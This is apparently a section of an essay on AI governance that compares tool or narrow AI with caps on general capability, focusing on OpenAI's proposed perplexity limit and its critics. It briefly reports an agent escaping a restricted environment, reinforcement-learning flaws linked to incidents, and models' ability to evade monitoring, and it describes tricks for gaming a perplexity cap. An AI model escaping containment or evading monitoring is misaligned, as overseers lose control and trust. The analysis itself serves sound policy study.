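In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks at least one of these is a tool. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well but is neither general nor autonomous, while a self-driving car acts on its own but only on roads. Aguirre would allow tools and prevent systems that combine all three, mainly through limits on computing power and stricter legal liability. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the odd-or-even experiments in the previous section, also argues for tool AI, meaning systems that people can control and use for particular goals.

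The proposal depends on keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence separate, and autonomy is the easiest of the three to add. If a general, intelligent model only answers questions, a short program can prompt it for the next action, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. Acting on a computer therefore reduces to answering questions, at one query per action. The answers are likely to be good, because Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would perform as agents from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Practice on long tasks would improve such an agent, but a strong model without autonomy already has most of the abilities it needs to act as one.

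Generality is much harder than autonomy to add from outside. No short program around AlphaFold will make it understand contract law, because AlphaFold doesn't contain that knowledge. Limiting a tool's generality is therefore more reliable than limiting its autonomy, although it also removes more of what customers want.

People who propose bounded AI want to know in advance what a system can't do. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture set out one such proposal in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Low benchmark scores can't establish what a system can't do, because a user may be able to supply what the model lacked, such as Python in the DeepSeekMath experiment.

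Drexler would limit the system from the outside, by restricting the information and resources it can reach. The filtering experiments suggest that such restrictions are necessary, because filtered models could still answer questions about biology when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

### Specialisation for the sake of performance

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer specialised AI because they expect it to work better, and they don't present it as a safety measure. They think a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either task.

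Goldfeder and colleagues argue partly from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats all others on average across all possible problems. A method does well on some problems by making assumptions that fail on others. They also point to negative transfer, in which tasks compete for a network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. They take mixture-of-experts models as a sign that even broad systems work best through internal specialisation.

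The no-free-lunch theorem gives little support for keeping AI narrow, because nearly all the possible problems it covers are random noise that nobody wants to solve. Law, chemistry and programming all use language, logic and arithmetic, so the same assumptions can suit all three. The training experiments found both negative and positive transfer.

Whether a specialist outperforms a generalist depends largely on how much data there is for its task. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 units of training, and a unit of training on other tasks is worth half a unit on the target task. With plenty of data, a specialist gets the full 100 units. A generalist that spends 50 units on the target task and 50 elsewhere gets the equivalent of 75. But if there are only 50 units of useful data for the target task, the specialist gets only 50 and the generalist still gets 75. AlphaFold had a large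 supply of protein sequences and known structures. A system for designing drug trials would have far fewer examples, so broad training would probably help it more.

The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose also offers little reassurance to people who want narrow AI for safety. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to beat humans at anything humans can do, and could learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system would be very general in Chollet's sense, and if it could quickly become the best protein folder, it might also quickly become the best hacker. Developers could keep the learning system to themselves and release only finished specialists, as in Drexler's separation of learning from competence. But Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to combine specialists into larger systems where one isn't enough, which raises the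 problem of combined services again.

### Leaving out only the dangerous abilities

A more modest plan is to build general models without a few specific abilities, such as designing pathogens or hacking. This works only if developers can remove one ability without doing too much damage to the rest. The filtering and removal experiments show that they can do this for facts about biology, though the model gets somewhat worse at medicine and the rest of biology. Nobody has tested whether a model can program well and still be unable to break into a computer.

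Regulators would also have to decide how to test for a missing ability. Suppose one company's model can plan laboratory work but lacks a crucial fact about a virus, while another company's model knows the fact but plans badly. Each would pass a test on its own, but a user with access to both would have a combination that neither company meant to provide. A sensible rule would test each model together with the documents, tools and other models that users can get. Such a rule would be much stronger, but a careful company could fail the test because of what a careless one had released.

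A list of named abilities is also only as good as people's guesses about what will be dangerous. The plan's advantage is that it needs very little separation between abilities. It can work for pathogens even if it fails for hacking, and companies can still sell general models.

### Capping general ability

The opposite approach limits all capabilities at once. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing a limit.

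Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit would be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, considers it a fancy way of having no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve is still a limit, but it is fair to say that nobody would yet enforce it.

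OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gave the next three words of a document probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. For *n* words,

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

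Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which Du and colleagues used to compare models of different sizes.

Better prediction also means better compression. An efficient code spends one bit on a word with a probability of 1/2 and three bits on one with a probability of 1/8. A better predictor gives the words that actually appear higher probabilities, so encoding them takes fewer bits. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data. He therefore wants companies to compare their progress by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it.

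OpenAI also published its own log-perplexity figures. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), they were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Such a limit could arrive soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but about five months at the new one.

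### Models with the same perplexity and different abilities

A cap on perplexity works only if models with the same perplexity have similar abilities. Du and colleagues found this for models of different sizes, but it may not hold after later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 4 reply to OpenAI, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the effects of later reinforcement learning.

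Reinforcement learning can have a large effect on capability. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that its loss was also roughly the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

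The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap might slow progress by predicting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index from their perplexity and release date. The sample was 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. With no cap, the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. Over three years, those rates would add about 21 and 40 points, respectively.

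A cap would therefore roughly halve the rate of progress at best, though the 95% interval for the remaining rate is 35% to 75% of the uncapped rate. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies, especially once a cap leaves them no other way to improve. They would presumably move staff and computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would reduce the slowdown.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan sees a danger in that shift because he thinks reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk that a model will behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap on pretraining could slow AI down but make it less safe at any given level of ability.

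### Ways around the measure

Companies could also make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to words that do occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A company could do this more discreetly by training its model to put 8% of its probability on a meaningless symbol, then ignoring that symbol when using the model. This would raise log-perplexity by about 0.08, which is the entire difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. An inspector with access to the model could spot this trick and correct for it, but might miss subtler changes to the training.

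Comparing companies is difficult even if they are all honest, because their models divide text into pieces in different ways. Two models that each need six bits to store a sentence predict it equally well. But if one divides the sentence into three pieces and the other into four, their perplexities per piece are 4 and 2.8. Researchers can fix this by measuring bits per letter, as long as the companies also agree on the text.

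OpenAI uses its own computer code as the test text. Critics suspect that its newer models look better partly because they trained on more code. The choice of text may not matter much for general models, because Ivanov found that perplexity on code, web pages and mixed text correlated strongly and gave similar results. But it would matter for specialised models. A model trained only on virus genomes would predict OpenAI's code badly, so a cap based on that test would not restrict it, however dangerous it was.

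Perplexity also can't be used to predict which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. This fits the evidence that abilities appear at different points as models grow. A limit of 0.70 is hard to justify if nobody knows whether hacking or pathogen design becomes possible above or below it.

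According to 凤凰网, Kaplan still wants to track perplexity, together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Perplexity also has an advantage over limits on computing power, including Aguirre's, because those limits would miss gains from using compute more efficiently. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz observes that a large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from such gains.

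### One plan needs what the other must avoid

Narrow AI would be impossible if all abilities moved together perfectly, although a cap on any one ability would then cap the rest. If abilities were completely unrelated, developers could easily build narrow AI, but a cap on a general measure wouldn't protect anyone.

Real benchmarks lie in between. Suppose that a general score explains 75% of the variance in every ability, as in several studies of benchmarks, and that the rest varies independently along a bell curve. About 4% of models exactly at the cap would then be at least as good at hacking as a typical model one standard deviation above it. Only about one model in 430 would be at least two standard deviations better at chemistry than at hacking. With correlations this strong, a cap would miss a few dangerous models, and a narrow model would be very unlikely to appear by accident.

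Both figures come from companies that weren't trying to get round a cap or build a narrow model. A cap would reward companies for finding improvements that its measure misses, so the correlation it relied on would weaken, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. A developer who wanted a narrow model would choose training data to suit, as DeepSeek did for programming with DeepSeek-Coder. In both cases, deliberate effort makes abilities less correlated than they are in a table of existing models, which makes narrow AI more feasible and a cap less reliable.

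The two plans can still work together. A cap on general ability would cover dangers nobody has named, and separate rules for biology and hacking would cover specialised models that fall below the cap.

### Would companies build narrow AI if they could?

Almost every leading language model is general, but this is mainly evidence about what companies want to sell. It doesn't show that narrow models are impossible. A simple calculation suggests why companies might prefer general ones. Suppose a company serves *n* markets and wants the equivalent of *L* units of training in each. A unit of training for one market is worth *t* units in each of the others. A single general model then needs

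total training = *n* × *L* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *t*)

while separate specialists need *n* × *L*. With ten markets and 100 units in each, the totals are as follows.

| Value of a unit in other markets (*t*) | One general model | Ten specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 182 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 526 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| −0.05 | 1,818 | 1,000 |

Even weak transfer nearly halves the cost of training, so a company may choose a general model even when specialists would work well. If transfer is slightly negative, specialists are cheaper to train. The calculation leaves out the cost of running a model. A small specialist can be much cheaper to run, so a company that handles billions of similar requests may prefer one.

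Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour specialists, because customers will ignore systems that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the fields that matter to them. Competition has favoured specialists in work on protein structures, but not in most office work, where a customer may need a contract, a spreadsheet and a translation on the same day.

Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents offer no compelling value over a collection of services, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The first claim looks doubtful now that the leading companies sell general models that act as agents. But Drexler allowed for agents as one kind of service, and companies can sell a capable agent without letting it run their business.

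Caution can also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, and Constantin quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. A company that left hacking out of its models would face the same problem, because it would lose customers who want AI to find flaws in their own software.

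Shared rules would remove that disadvantage for companies that obey them, but each company would still gain by quietly selling a more general system. Aguirre's proposal for stricter liability addresses this incentive. If developers had to pay for the harm done by an autonomous general system but faced ordinary liability for a specialised tool, the specialised tool could become cheaper even where transfer between tasks favours a general model.
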